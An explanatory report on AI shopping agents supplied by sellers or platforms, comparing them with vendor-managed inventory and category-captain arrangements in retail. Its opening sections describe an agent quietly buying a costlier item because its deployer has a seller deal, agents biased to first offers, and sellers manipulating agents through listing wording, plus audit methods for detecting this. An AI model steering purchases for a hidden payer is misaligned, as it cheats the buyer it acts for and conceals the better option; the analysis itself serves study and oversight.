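# AI agents supplied by the seller acting on behalf of the buyer

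## What it means for a seller to supply the buyer's agent

A seller-supplied agent is software that chooses, orders or negotiates for a buyer but comes from the seller, from a marketplace that also sells, or from a firm that sellers pay. Recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The buyer describes what they want in ordinary words, and the software searches, compares and pays. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks such an agent for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the second seller. The price is under the user's limit, so the user sees nothing to complain about and may never learn of the lower offer.

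The user in this story is the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The seller is the counterparty, the other side of the transaction. The developer trained the model, and the deployer offers the agent to users and sets its instructions; one company can be both. Deployers put those instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives with the user's request and which the user ordinarily does not see. Riedl and Desai observe that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the user's instructions below those of the platform and of the business building on it. The $450 purchase does not depend on that ranking, because the user asked for a price under $500, the deployer asked for a particular seller, and the agent can obey both.

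The deployer here has a conflict of interest because it controls the agent and gains from choices that are worse for the buyer. It would still have this conflict if the agent bought at $425 despite the deal. Buying at $450 because of the deal is steering, which means moving a buyer towards an option because that option pays the agent's provider. If the $450 item had been the deployer's own product, the steering would have been self-preferencing.

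Not everyone reserves the word "principal" for the buyer. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), apply it to anyone who deploys an agent, businesses included. On that usage a marketplace's shopping assistant has the marketplace for its principal, which may well be the more accurate description of how some assistants work. It is presumably not what shoppers suppose when the assistant offers to buy something for them. (In law the word brings a duty of loyalty with it, and whether that duty reaches the companies behind the software is a separate dispute.)

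### Four questions about any arrangement

Some arrangements expose the buyer much more than others. In most cases, the difference depends on who provides the agent, who pays the provider, who can see the options the agent rejected, and who bears the loss from a bad purchase. In the example, the deployer provides the agent, the seller charging $450 pays the deployer, only the deployer can see the rejected $425 offer, and the user pays $25 more.

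| Arrangement | Who provides the agent | Who pays the provider | Who can see rejected options | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own agent | The seller | The buyer, through the price of the goods | The seller; rivals' goods never enter the comparison | The buyer, unless the seller takes goods back |
| Agent of a marketplace that also sells | The marketplace | Buyers of its own goods; outside sellers, through commissions and advertising | The marketplace | The buyer, unless returns are possible |
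| Agent that lives on commission or advertising | A firm with no goods of its own | Sellers | The firm | The buyer, unless returns are possible |
| Agent the buyer owns and configures | The buyer, usually with a developer's model | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |

The last column barely changes. Reputation and the law can restrain a provider that bears none of the loss, but reputation is a weak restraint when customers cannot see what they missed.

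A seller's own agent is the least deceptive of the supplied kinds, so long as the buyer knows whose it is. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends that merchants have a separate agent with an openly commercial role, verified facts about the goods, and tools that can complete the sale. A general-purpose assistant would then be free to tell a customer that nothing on offer meets their requirements. Riedl and Desai make a similar distinction. OpenAI's rules approved of a seller's assistant that responded to a question about a competitor's product by offering to describe the seller's own similar products. If a platform gives the same instruction to an agent it offers as help with shopping, the agent is working for the platform while the user believes otherwise. Still, knowing that an agent works for the seller helps buyers less once they have handed over the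 decisions, such as when to reorder printer ink and how much to buy.

The marketplace case is less clear. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes representatives, who act for one party as a lawyer does, from go-betweens, who move back and forth between parties as a matchmaker does. A marketplace is a go-between, so when it supplies an agent to the shopper, it appears to offer a representative while still earning from both sides. Amazon is the obvious example. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that the company does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

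An agent funded by commissions or advertising can steer buyers even though it has no products of its own to favor. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent of this kind that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. This business model can arise without bad intentions. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and Shahidi and colleagues see one possible outcome in which agents, like search engines, are free to users and funded by advertisers.

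How sharp the conflict is then depends on the payment scheme. Suppose every seller pays the provider 5 per cent of the sale. The provider earns $22.50 on the $450 item and $21.25 on the $425 one, and $1.25 is a feeble reason to cheat a customer. If only the $450 seller pays, the provider is comparing $22.50 with nothing. So "the agent earns commission" tells a buyer rather little. The buyer would need to know whether the commission differs between the options. (Even an equal commission leaves the provider preferring a purchase to no purchase.)

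The alternative to all of these is an agent that the buyer owns and configures. Kapoor and colleagues call this an agent advocate. It runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and the user can see and control what it does. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, contrast "bring-your-own" agents with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies for use on its own site. They expect the buyer's own agent to match the buyer's preferences better and to compare prices across sites. They also list drawbacks. The buyer has to set up the agent, pay for the computing, and do without the platform's internal data, and the platform may slow the agent down or block it.

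Ownership of an agent is a matter of degree, because hardly any buyer will train the model it runs on. In a variant that Riedl and Desai consider, an agent shopping for a phonograph passes over the cheapest seller for one that has pledged to end animal cruelty, because that cause fits the values on which the developer trained the model. This is not steering, since no one paid to influence the choice. But the buyer still pays more because of the developer's preference, and Riedl and Desai count that as a failure of loyalty.

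### Vendor-managed inventory as a precedent

Long before language models, shops let their suppliers do their ordering. In vendor-managed inventory (VMI), the supplier decides when and how much stock to send to the retailer. *A review of Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI)* (Marquès, Thierry and colleagues, 2010) explains that the supplier works from the same information the retailer previously used to place its own orders. According to *The problem with programs* (MHL News, 2004), a VMI retailer takes ownership on delivery, whereas under consignment the supplier owns the stock until the retailer sells it, and so waits longer for its money. A common measure of the service is the fill rate, which *Note on Inventory Service Levels*, an MIT teaching note, defines as the share of demand that a firm meets from stock on hand. *Campbell Soup's Continuous Replenishment Program* (Cachon and Fisher, 1997)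 analyses a programme in which Campbell Soup's target was a fill rate of 99 per cent, which means that the retailer can immediately supply 99 of every 100 tins customers want.

Vendor-managed inventory (VMI) is the closest long-standing example of a seller making the buyer's purchasing decisions. It creates a clear conflict of interest because the supplier earns money on what it ships, while the retailer pays for the goods and stores them. A review by Marquès and colleagues cites earlier research warning that the supplier will push goods onto the customer if there is no upper limit on stock. The two firms usually guard against this by agreeing on minimum and maximum stock levels in advance, and one contract in the review adds penalties if the supplier goes outside them.

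Retailers have also shifted the loss from overstocking to suppliers. By 2004, according to MHL News, Wal-Mart was paying for goods under vendor-managed inventory (VMI) only when they sold, which in effect turned VMI back into consignment. A supplier that overstocks such a customer ties up its own money. Wal-Mart could insist on these terms because it had bargaining power that a person buying a phonograph lacks.

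The comparison is weak in other ways too. VMI joins firms that deal with each other week after week, and either can end the arrangement. Both know that the supplier is making the decisions. The retailer can count the stock and spot a bad decision from an overfull warehouse or an empty shelf, whereas the user has nothing that would reveal the $425 offer. Blatherwick (1998), in *Vendor‐managed inventory*, argued that the method works when major retailers and major suppliers have constructive and open relations, which an anonymous shopper can hardly bring about.

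Perhaps a more important difference is in what the seller decides. A VMI supplier typically chooses quantities and dates for goods that the retailer has already agreed to carry. In Campbell's programme, the wholesale price was also constant. The supplier doesn't choose between rival sellers at different prices, which is the choice that accounted for the $25. A category captain, a supplier that a retailer asks to advise on or manage a whole product category including rival brands, comes closer to doing so. We can therefore learn a good deal about overselling from VMI, but much less about steering.

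### Why a buyer might accept

A careful buyer may have good reason to use an agent supplied by the seller, because sellers often know more. According to MHL News, the independent retailers who first handed over their ordering frequently lacked the tools and information to forecast demand, while their suppliers had both. A supplier that sees the stock of many customers can also fill its lorries and plan its production better, which creates savings that the two sides may share. A small firm may choose such an agent simply because it then needs no purchasing staff.

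Consumers also have reasons to use a platform's agent. It works immediately, and it can draw on data about the platform's goods that an outside agent lacks. Shahidi and colleagues make the general point that people will sensibly delegate even to an agent that makes somewhat worse decisions than they would, if it saves enough effort. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), says agents might help the people who find shopping around hardest, including vulnerable consumers.

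The $25 is the buyer's loss compared with using a loyal agent. A user who would otherwise have spent an evening searching and paid $470 is still better off with the disloyal agent than with none. People who disagree about seller-supplied agents are sometimes just making different comparisons, one with a loyal agent and the other with no agent.

### Disloyalty, incompetence and manipulation

An agent can make a bad purchase without being disloyal. Riedl and Desai distinguish loyalty from what they call the errant tool problem, and they mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, which nobody seems to have wanted. The competition authority likewise distinguishes an agent that is not a "faithful servant" from the errors that even faithful agents can make. Incompetence can also be systematic. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an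 experiment, Magentic Marketplace, in which shopping agents favoured the first proposal they received so heavily that response speed had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

A seller with no tie to the agent's provider can exploit such habits by filling a product description with keywords and anchoring language, such as a high figure that makes the real price look low, because agents choose such listings more often. This is manipulation, and the provider may be as much a victim of it as the buyer.

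The $450 purchase could have come about in any of these ways, and changing one thing and running the request again shows which. If the agent buys at $425 once the deal is removed, the deal was the cause. If it buys whichever offer comes first, with or without the deal, it is incompetent. If its choice changes when the persuasive wording is removed from the more expensive listing, that listing's seller manipulated it. Each cause needs a different remedy. A more capable model might not have bought the $31.43 eggs, but it would follow an instruction to favour the $450 seller at least as well as a less capable one.

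When a platform supplies the buyer's agent, a flaw it leaves unfixed can eventually affect the buyer in much the same way as an instruction to be disloyal. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* describes a platform that finds, by trial and error, that ranking high-bidding sellers first raises its revenue. This happens because the shopping agent gives too much weight to whatever comes first. The platform need not know this, and no one has told the agent to be disloyal. But if the platform also supplies the agent, it profits from the flaw and has little reason to fix it.

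### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence on vendor-managed inventory (VMI) includes stock counts from working firms, taken from company case histories and from broader statistical studies and surveys. It can show whether buyers gained and under what contracts, though companies are presumably more willing to publish their successes. Airline reservation terminals and automated ad bidding, which sellers supplied to buyers, are closer to steering the buyer, because the provider influenced which options the buyer reached or what the buyer paid. Researchers use formal models to work out when a seller who decides for the buyer will decide well, and the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about what each side knows and who bears the loss.

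Experiments on AI models can isolate what causes a model's behavior. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), for example, puts shopping agents in a mock store where the researchers control each product's position, promotions and sponsorship. Such tests show what a model does under given conditions, but they cannot show that any deployer has created those conditions. They also don't measure harm to people, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explicitly distinguishes a model's choice of product from the benefit someone gets from it. Measuring harm requires experiments with human shoppers, which can also test whether disclosure helps. Negotiation experiments show what happens when the agent inadvertently reveals the buyer's willingness to pay, the highest price the buyer would accept.

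Only observing or auditing agents in use provides direct evidence of what providers are doing now. The most informative audit would be a paired test, which repeats the same request with only the sponsor or commission changed and compares the agent's choices. A provider could readily run this test on its own agent, but an outsider usually cannot because they have no way to switch off a real commission.

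## Company case histories of vendor-managed inventory

### Nappies and the first automatic orders

American grocery chains overstocked their warehouses before any supplier managed their inventory. Manufacturers in the early 1980s relied heavily on temporary discounts, and the chains responded with forward buying, which means ordering far more than they needed while the price was low. By 1985, warehouses held more than three months' supply of many brands, according to *Procter & Gamble* (Clark, 1995), a Harvard Business School teaching case.

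Procter & Gamble (P&G) tried a different arrangement that year with a medium-sized grocery chain. The chain sent P&G daily figures on what its warehouse had shipped to its stores, and P&G used them to decide how much to deliver. The chain carried less stock, ran short less often and eliminated several purchasing jobs. P&G's own benefit was unclear, and the new process cost it more than taking orders. These results suggest that P&G was not using the arrangement to push goods onto the chain.

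A second trial followed in 1986 with a large discount chain, and in April 1988 P&G began placing orders automatically for another, whose chief executive had suggested that P&G simply ship goods when the sales data showed a need. The two firms replaced promotional deals with a constant allowance that left the net price about the same. Clark names none of these retailers, but the last was presumably Wal-Mart, whose arrangement with P&G is the most famous case of a seller ordering for a buyer. Transport Topics' *Procter & Gamble Reworks Shipping* dates their partnership to 1988, and so does CIO's *It All Began with Drayer*, an interview with Ralph Drayer, the P&G vice-president who sold Wal-Mart the idea. The accounts differ on the earlier history, and CIO dates the start of the work behind the first prototype, at a St Louis grocer called Schnucks, to 1980.

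P&G benefited later, and in 1993 its sales through retailers in the programme grew 4 per cent more than those through other retailers. Drayer thought that some of this came at the expense of competing products, because P&G's goods now ran out less often, cost shoppers less and came in more varieties. Some of the difference arose because faster-growing retailers had been more willing to join. The nappy division used the programme as a selling point for separate boys' and girls' nappies, which doubled the number of its products in an already crowded category. A supplier can evidently take sales from its rivals this way without sending the retailer unwanted stock or having a category captain's control over rival brands.

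### Campbell Soup's rules

Campbell Soup shipped from its plant warehouses to retailers' distribution centres. Cachon and Fisher describe its rules in enough detail for readers to consider whom each rule served.

Retailers paid a constant wholesale price, though they could still run promotions for their own customers. This removed the reason for forward buying. It also protected the retailers, because a supplier that controls the quantities could otherwise ship most when its price was highest. In exchange, they gave up the chance to buy at a discount. Campbell believed its own demand had become somewhat steadier as a result, which helps a manufacturer plan production.

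Every weekday morning the retailers sent Campbell an electronic report of stock and demand, which both sides needed so that Campbell could match deliveries to sales. Campbell also needed information that only the retailers could supply, namely when a promotion would begin and end and how much they expected to sell. In 43 per cent of promotions, demand on the first day was at least five times the average of the five days before. Without advance notice of promotions, Cachon and Fisher calculate, Campbell would have had to keep 70 days' worth of average demand in the retailers' warehouses to cover 99 per cent of promotional demand.

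Each day, Campbell's system set a minimum stock level for each product, and Campbell shipped enough of any product below its minimum to bring it back to at least that level. Campbell and the retailer both lose a sale when a shelf is empty, so their interests mostly coincide, but they differ over how high the minimum should be because the retailer pays for the stock. Cachon and Fisher found that lowering the target fill rate from 99 to 95 per cent would not save much stock, contrary to what some people at Campbell supposed. The stock required rises slowly until the fill rate reaches about 99.5 per cent and steeply after that, so the retailers paid little for the extra service at Campbell's target.

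Campbell's rule about trucks is awkward because it could send the retailer goods that its stock level did not call for. Campbell sent only full truckloads of about 20 pallets, and if the products below their minimum did not fill the last truck, it added more goods until the truck was full. If the minimums called for 43 pallets, for example, the third truck would carry the 3 that the retailer still needed and 17 that it did not need yet. Soup keeps, so the retailer would eventually sell the 17, and it might get a lower price because transport was cheaper. But the staff receiving the delivery would find it hard to tell this practice from overselling. Hammer and Bernasconi (2016), in *Best Practice in Implementing VMI*, a handbook for the European grocery trade, insist that the two firms agree on full truckloads in advance and put them in the contract, so that unnecessary stock does not pile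 up at the buyer.

The total fell despite anything the trucks added. In early tests with four retailers, Campbell controlled the stock in their distribution centres and cut it by 50 per cent, while service rose slightly, from 98.7 to 99.5 per cent. Campbell did not track what happened to its own stock.

### Whether the supplier had to decide

Cachon and Fisher then asked whether better rules could improve results further. Campbell gave them a year of daily data from the four retailers. They set their rules using the first half of the data and tested them in simulation on the second half.

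Their forecast for an ordinary Tuesday starts from the previous Tuesday and corrects for part of the last error:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.31 × (actual demand − old forecast)

A separate formula forecasts promotions. The rules then calculate a reorder point, the level below which a product needs restocking:

reorder point = forecast demand over (2 + Δ) days + M × σ × √(2 + Δ)

The 2 is the number of days a shipment takes to arrive, and Δ allows for extra days spent waiting for a truck to fill. The second term is safety stock, which grows with σ, the usual size of the forecast error, and with M, a safety factor chosen to keep the fill rate high.

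Each pallet gets a priority according to how far the product is below its reorder point. If a product has a reorder point of 500 cases, a stock of 350 and 60 cases to a pallet, it needs three pallets. The first has a priority of 150, the second 90 and the third 30. Trucks take the pallets with the highest priorities first, and pallets that would only partly fill a truck wait for another day. Shipments are therefore rounded down to full trucks, whereas Campbell rounded up.

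In the simulation, the new rules cut stock to 33 per cent below the level Campbell had achieved and 66 per cent below what the retailers had originally held. The second figure is less certain because it rests on Campbell's own estimate that it had already cut the original stock by about half. Cachon and Fisher estimated the total saving at about 1.2 per cent of the cost of the goods, in a trade where profit margins are usually below 3 per cent. Service fell slightly at two of the four retailers, which may explain some of the reduction in stock. The test also excluded new and seasonal products, which are the hardest to forecast.

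More important for a buyer, they remark that Campbell did not need to run these rules itself. The retailers could have run them and sent Campbell an order every day, with the same results. The savings came from data and better rules, regardless of who applied them. This conclusion is easier to believe because Campbell had sponsored the project. It implies that a buyer can in principle use the seller's forecasting methods, or equally good ones, and still decide what to order.

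The argument strictly applies only to the simulation. In the live tests Campbell changed the price, the flow of data and the decision-maker together, so nobody can now say how much of the 50 per cent came from each. Cachon and Fisher also accept that a supplier that can see everyone's stock might allocate scarce goods or schedule its factories better. They cite work by Clark and Hammond in which electronic ordering combined with vendor management lowered retailers' stock more than electronic ordering alone. The extra reduction may not come from letting the supplier decide. A P&G manager in Clark's case study described electronic data exchange without other changes as little more than "a fancy electronic fax", and a retailer that only sends its old orders electronically keeps the same ordering rules and the same reasons for forward buying.

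P&G's nappy division spent $1.5 million in 1991 on a system that it could extend to any number of customers. A small grocer would have to fund its own system, so the only rules available may be those the supplier writes.

When the Italian pasta maker Barilla proposed to decide deliveries to its distributors, they objected to losing control and to giving Barilla more power. *Key Takeaways Document* (Bitran, 2004), a set of class notes from MIT, lists three doubts about trust, namely whether Barilla would share the gains, whether it would share the losses, and whether it could do the job. Barilla responded by trying the method in two distribution centres that it ran itself, with marked success. This was good evidence that Barilla could do the job, but it hardly settled whether Barilla would share gains and losses with distributors, because in those centres it was managing its own stock.

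### Kmart's empty shelves

The best-documented failure occurred at Kmart, then the second-largest American retail chain. Its programme, Partners in Merchandise, let more than 300 suppliers see its sales and stock figures and replenish its goods without waiting for orders. *Blue light blues* (Moad, 1995), an article in the trade paper *PC Week*, reports that by late 1994 Kmart and its customers increasingly found important items out of stock, including some that Kmart was heavily advertising. Kmart officials counted this among the main reasons for the company's losses, which had reached $82 million that year. Virginia Rago, the new head of information systems, sped up the removal of suppliers from the programme, and according to Moad's sources their number fell to about 50.

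Moad gives two causes for Kmart's shortages. Many suppliers lacked the expertise to use the system or had not yet adapted their working methods to it. The system also tended to treat all suppliers alike, though a maker of seasonal goods needs different rules from a maker of goods that sell in huge volumes every week. Both causes are failures of competence rather than exploitation, because a supplier that wanted to exploit Kmart would have sent too much, and Kmart complained that too little arrived.

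This account calls for some caution because much of it comes from Rago, other Kmart officials and unnamed sources. Kmart had ousted the executive who built the system, and he did not respond to Moad's requests for an interview. New managers have a reason to blame a predecessor's software.

Others thought Kmart's retreat was a mistake. The consultant Ken Morris compared the company to someone who has a slightly rusty Cadillac in the front yard but goes back to an old bicycle. J.C. Penney had credited a similar system with an 11.9 per cent rise in sales in 1992. Rago replied that Kmart was revising the programme and planned to add replenishment rules suited to each type of product, which is close to what Cachon and Fisher were recommending for soup. Andre Martin, a distribution consultant, told Moad that a few suppliers are easy to manage, but that as their number grows a retailer eventually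 loses control of what is coming in.

Accounts of Kmart's use of VMI differ on the order of events. In Hammer and Bernasconi's later version, Kmart cut its suppliers from 300 to 50 and adopted VMI, then found that its own buyers sometimes forecast better than the suppliers did. Moad's account, which puts VMI before the cut, is safer to rely on because it was written at the time.

### Have suppliers overfilled their customers?

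There is good reason to fear that a supplier will fill the customer's warehouse to improve its own sales figures, because sellers do this outside vendor-managed inventory. Channel stuffing means shipping a customer more than it can sell in the normal course of business, often just before the end of a quarter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has pursued several companies over such practices. In a complaint, the SEC (2015) alleged that an executive at the technology company OCZ kept shipping goods to its largest customer to raise reported revenue, after learning that the customer could not pay for what it already had.

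Other cases are similar. According to the commission's order, as recounted by Cooley PubCo (2024), quarter-end incentives at the animal-health company Elanco left distributors with more stock than they could sell. The law firm Debevoise (2019) describes allegations that executives at the engine maker PSI induced customers to order engines they did not need and to accept others early. The server maker Super Micro allegedly went further and shipped goods before customers had authorised it, according to CFO Dive.

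None of these accounts describes a VMI contract. At Elanco and PSI, customers still placed the orders, so the sellers had to offer them inducements. VMI is a concern because a supplier that controls the orders would not need to do this. However, a retailer using VMI reports its own stock, often daily, and can see when it is building up.

There is little good evidence that suppliers have abused VMI itself to meet sales targets, but that is only weak evidence that such abuse is rare. The commission acts when a company misleads investors, so it would have no case against a supplier that overfilled a retailer's warehouse but recorded the revenue correctly. The retailer would probably complain in private or end the arrangement.

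Thomas, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *From Stuffing to Streamlining*, describe how drug makers and distributors had to replace "investment buying" with inventory service agreements in the early 2000s. The agreements were meant to improve decisions through shared figures on demand and stock. The excess stock had built up before this closer sharing, while buyers were still placing their own orders, as with forward buying in groceries.

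### What the agreements say

Firms that sign VMI agreements seem to expect the problem, judging by the safeguards recommended by Hammer and Bernasconi. They prefer to set the usual minimum and maximum stock levels in days of sales rather than units, so that the limits adjust as demand changes. With weekly deliveries, firms often agree on at least 7 days' supply and at most 10. The handbook does not discuss a weakness of this method. Some systems calculate days of supply partly from forecast demand, so an optimistic forecast by the supplier raises the maximum stock level.

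For scorecards, the handbook advises firms to write at least one measure of stock and one of availability into the contract. Under its sample contract, the two sides discuss the results every month, and availability is to rise by 2 per cent while stock falls by four days' sales. Using both measures matters because a supplier judged on availability alone could get a perfect score by overstocking the warehouse.

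The sample contract's financial terms are less balanced. If a product runs out repeatedly, the retailer may give formal notice and then bill the supplier for the profit it loses the next time, plus a fee. The contract sets no matching charge for exceeding the maximum, and it leaves the parties to fill in what happens when the supplier misses its targets. A supplier who signed it unchanged would therefore have a financial reason to overstock, in addition to the one its sales targets already give it. Formal models address what the penalties on each side should be. The sample also gives the retailer no right to return excess goods, though it omits terms that the main supply contract would normally cover, and returns may be among them. A retailer strong enough to obtain consignment, as Wal-Mart in effect did, hardly needs a returns clause.

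The buyer's strongest protection is the right to override the supplier. Under co-managed inventory, the supplier calculates each order, but the buyer must approve it. Some Swiss firms use full VMI for their regular goods and co-managed inventory for promotions, where the buyer's own knowledge matters most. Co-managed inventory keeps most of the seller's expertise, but the buyer's staff must spend time reviewing orders. It is also more common than the terminology suggests because, according to the handbook, firms sometimes use the term VMI even when the buyer still approves the orders.

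Dorling (2004), in *Determinants of Successful Vendor Managed Inventory and Strategic Supply Chain Relationships*, found that vendor-managed inventory (VMI) agreements in New Zealand's food industry were mostly informal and verbal. When 50 practitioners in 11 European countries rated what makes a VMI relationship succeed, they put trust first and the contract near the bottom, perhaps because partners who trust each other rarely consult the contract. The ratings come from people already involved in VMI projects and would be poor advice for a buyer who has no history with the seller.

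### Who tells the stories

Most of these histories come from people with a stake in them. Campbell supplied its own figures for the early tests. Dorling managed the project between a food manufacturer and a supermarket group from which he reports higher sales, better service and lower stock. Hammer and Bernasconi say they aim to spread the use of VMI, and their project team included someone from a firm that sells VMI software. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they do affect which companies' numbers are published, since a retailer whose supplier overstocked it has little to gain from a case study, and the supplier has even less to gain.

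Even enthusiasts concede that many projects disappoint. The handbook repeats an estimate that three projects in ten are great successes, four achieve less than the firms hoped and three fail. Zachariassen, de Haas and Bürkland (2014), in *Vendor Managed Inventory*, cite an earlier claim that only three or four companies in ten succeed. They reviewed 71 papers and found that 44 were mathematical models, while few of the studies of real firms examined both the buyer and the supplier. A case history that follows one side can report that a retailer's stock fell by half but omit a rise in the supplier's costs, such as P&G's in 1985. It also lacks a comparison with similar retailers that kept their own buyers, which only statistical studies of many firms can begin to provide.

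## Statistical and survey studies of suppliers who decide for retailers

Campbell Soup's tests could not show whether its retailers gained from letting the supplier decide or only from sharing their data. *Beyond Information Sharing* (2014) examines this question using records of individual items at distributors, which buy goods from a manufacturer and resell them. In other collaborative programmes, a distributor shares its data but still places its own orders, so any additional benefit under VMI comes from letting the supplier decide. These distributors did benefit more from VMI than from sharing information alone.

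This does not necessarily contradict Cachon and Fisher's argument that Campbell's retailers could have run the new rules themselves, since the distributors presumably had no rules as good as the supplier's. Selection is a harder problem, because if manufacturers first take over the goods with the steadiest demand, those goods will look well managed no matter who orders them.

### When the supplier owns the stock

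Wal-Mart's remedy for overstocking was to pay for goods only once they sold. Choi (2016), in *Moral Hazard, Power, and Risk Sharing in Scan-Based Trading*, examined how this affects the retailer's behaviour. Scan-based trading combines vendor-managed inventory (VMI) with consignment, so the supplier owns the goods in the shop until they are scanned at the till. Choi expected moral hazard, meaning the shop would take less care of the goods because the supplier bore the loss.

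The idea for the study came from an interview at Shamrock Foods, a dairy company that was losing 9 per cent of its stock between delivery and checkout. The operations manager thought 2 per cent was normal and blamed scan-based trading, but had no data to prove it. Choi found data at a large American bakery company that supplied four supermarket chains, two under ordinary vendor-managed inventory (VMI) and two under scan-based trading. The data covered 96 products in 36 stores over 168 days in 2015. The bakery decided the deliveries under both contracts, so they differed mainly in who owned the bread on the shelf.

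Choi measured two kinds of loss. The bakery's credit records showed how much bread was damaged or out of date. Nobody counted the shelves every day, so Choi estimated theft and misplacement from deliveries and sales. Bread lasts seven days, so if a store received 12 more loaves than it sold or wrote off on Monday, but sold only 8 more than it received over the next six days, Choi counted the other 4 as lost.

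Under scan-based trading, each store had about 0.9 more damaged or expired units and 0.7 more missing units of each product per day, compared with an average of 37 units on the shelf. At the average price of $2.41, these extra losses come to about $27 a week for each product in each store. Losses were also higher when an outside firm delivered the bread. This fits the same explanation, because the bakery could not watch that firm's drivers either.

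The study's weak point is that it covered only four chains. Badly run chains might prefer scan-based trading and also lose more bread. Choi tried to correct for this by predicting each chain's contract from the number of postal areas it served, on the theory that smaller chains need to save money to expand. But this number takes only four values, one per chain. Even with 53,760 daily observations, any other difference between the two scan-based chains and the other two could produce the same result.

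The finding is still plausible, and it complicates the case for consignment. Under consignment, the retailer has less reason to look after what arrives, though it still loses its profit on a loaf that nobody can buy. A buyer who can return anything for free is in much the same position.

### Suppliers who advise on their rivals' brands

A category captain, unlike the bakery, also advises the retailer on rivals' brands. According to *Economic Impact of Category Captaincy* (Viswanathan, Narasimhan and John, 2021), the retailer gives the captain confidential sales figures for every brand in the category. The captain then recommends which products to add, which to drop and where to shelve them. The captain often pays for this role, either directly or by providing staff.

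The practice is common. *When should Retailers Use a Category Captain* (2018) reports that five of the seven retailers in a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry sometimes used captains, and that Tesco has used them in many categories. One reason is that a supermarket manages far more categories than it can study closely, while a manufacturer may know one of them very well.

*Is Retail Category Management Worth the Effort* (Gooner, Morgan and Perreault, 2011) reports the largest survey of how retailers fare when a supplier decides for them. The researchers approached all 590 supermarket buying offices in the United States and obtained 347 usable questionnaires on 35 kinds of product, from flour to disposable nappies. Participating chains accounted for about 60 per cent of the country's supermarket sales. The manager who knew each category best answered questions about its most influential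 supplier, which on average provided 47 per cent of the category's sales. A year later the researchers collected figures on growth in sales, profit and market share for 256 of the 347.

Categories did better when someone managed them intensively, and having a captain increased both the intensity of management and the category's performance. On average, captains behaved no more opportunistically than other lead suppliers, and the other suppliers caused less trouble where there was a captain. Retailers had feared that a captain would slant its analysis towards its own brands and that other suppliers would retaliate, for example by withholding promotional money.

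An earlier survey of the British supermarket trade by Morgan, Kaleka and Gooner (2007) was less reassuring. According to Gooner and colleagues, it found that more influential lead suppliers behaved more opportunistically, which hurt the grocers' performance. Two of its three researchers also worked on the later survey, so a difference in outlook is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The surveys covered different countries, and having influence is not quite the same as being captain.

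Both surveys also measure only the opportunism that somebody noticed. The retailers Gooner and colleagues interviewed believed they could usually detect it, but a manager who had missed a slanted analysis would believe this too. The growth figures are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the captain, but they cannot show how much faster a category would have grown with an equally diligent but impartial adviser.

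### What captains do to the shelf

Viswanathan and colleagues studied sales rather than opinions. A frozen-food manufacturer told them which of 24 American grocery chains had a category captain between March 2010 and December 2011, and which company it was. They combined this with sales and price data for every product. Two manufacturers made almost 75 per cent of the category's sales, and either could be the captain.

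In the raw data, chains carried similar numbers of products under each arrangement, averaging 55 when the larger manufacturer was captain, 58 when the smaller one was, and 56 when the retailer managed the category itself. Chains with captains tended to have larger stores, and only one chain switched between having a captain and having none. The researchers therefore built a model of how shoppers choose, how firms set prices and what each extra product costs to carry, and used it to estimate what would happen if a given chain changed its arrangement.

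They estimated that adding a product costs an average-sized chain $370 a quarter when the retailer manages the category and about $292 under a captain. Captains accordingly stocked more products in total, but they replaced some of their rivals' slower sellers with their own. In a simulated chain that had been managing the category itself, the effects depended heavily on which manufacturer took over:

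| | Larger manufacturer as captain | Smaller manufacturer as captain |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's profit | up 8.2% | up 1.2% |
| Larger manufacturer's profit | up 23% | down 15% |
| Smaller manufacturer's profit | down 11% | down 4.5% |
| Shoppers | worse off | better off |

The retailer, who is the buyer here, gains in both cases. The smaller manufacturer loses money even as captain, because it pays for the planning, but it loses more if its rival is captain. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that captains can benefit shoppers, but this happens only when the smaller manufacturer is captain. They also say that the smaller manufacturer would never be chosen, since both the retailer and the larger manufacturer earn more when the larger one is captain. Their own data fit this prediction badly, because the smaller manufacturer was captain at many chains.

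*On the Competitive and Collaborative Implications of Category Captainship* (Alan, Dotson and Kurtuluş, 2017) uses 52 weeks of sales data on 110 products to study a change in one shelf-stable food category at an American grocery chain. The retailer's prices had been too high. Its average product cost 72 cents, 7 cents more than in the rest of the market, and its own brand cost 13 cents more than competitors' own brands. In week 21 it adopted a new product range and new prices with the help of a captain, the second-largest supplier in the category behind the retailer's own brand.

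Weekly sales rose 37 per cent, and Alan and colleagues attribute 19 percentage points of that to the captain's involvement. The captain's sales rose 42 per cent on the same basis, and the retailer's own brand gained 14 per cent. One competing manufacturer gained 37 per cent, while two others lost 18 and 33 per cent.

The products that lost shelf presence were those most like the retailer's own brand in size and price, while the captain's closest competitors tended to gain it. Alan and colleagues infer that the retailer was protecting its own brand, which would mean that the most visible favouritism in this case served the buyer. They estimate that category sales would have risen 23 per cent without this protection.

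The study had no comparison chain without a captain. The weeks after the change included Thanksgiving, Christmas and Easter, and the researchers adjusted for the season using holidays and the number of people searching Google for recipes with the product. The retailer could have cut its high prices without a captain if it had noticed them, but its failure to notice is some evidence that the captain was useful.

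### Firewalls

A category captain that sees its rivals' confidential figures can use them against those rivals. Gundlach and Loff (2018) list this among the ways captains may exclude competitors, along with passing the figures to colleagues elsewhere in the company. The FTC recommends that captains set up strict internal firewalls to stop their category advisers from sharing what they learn with the rest of the firm.

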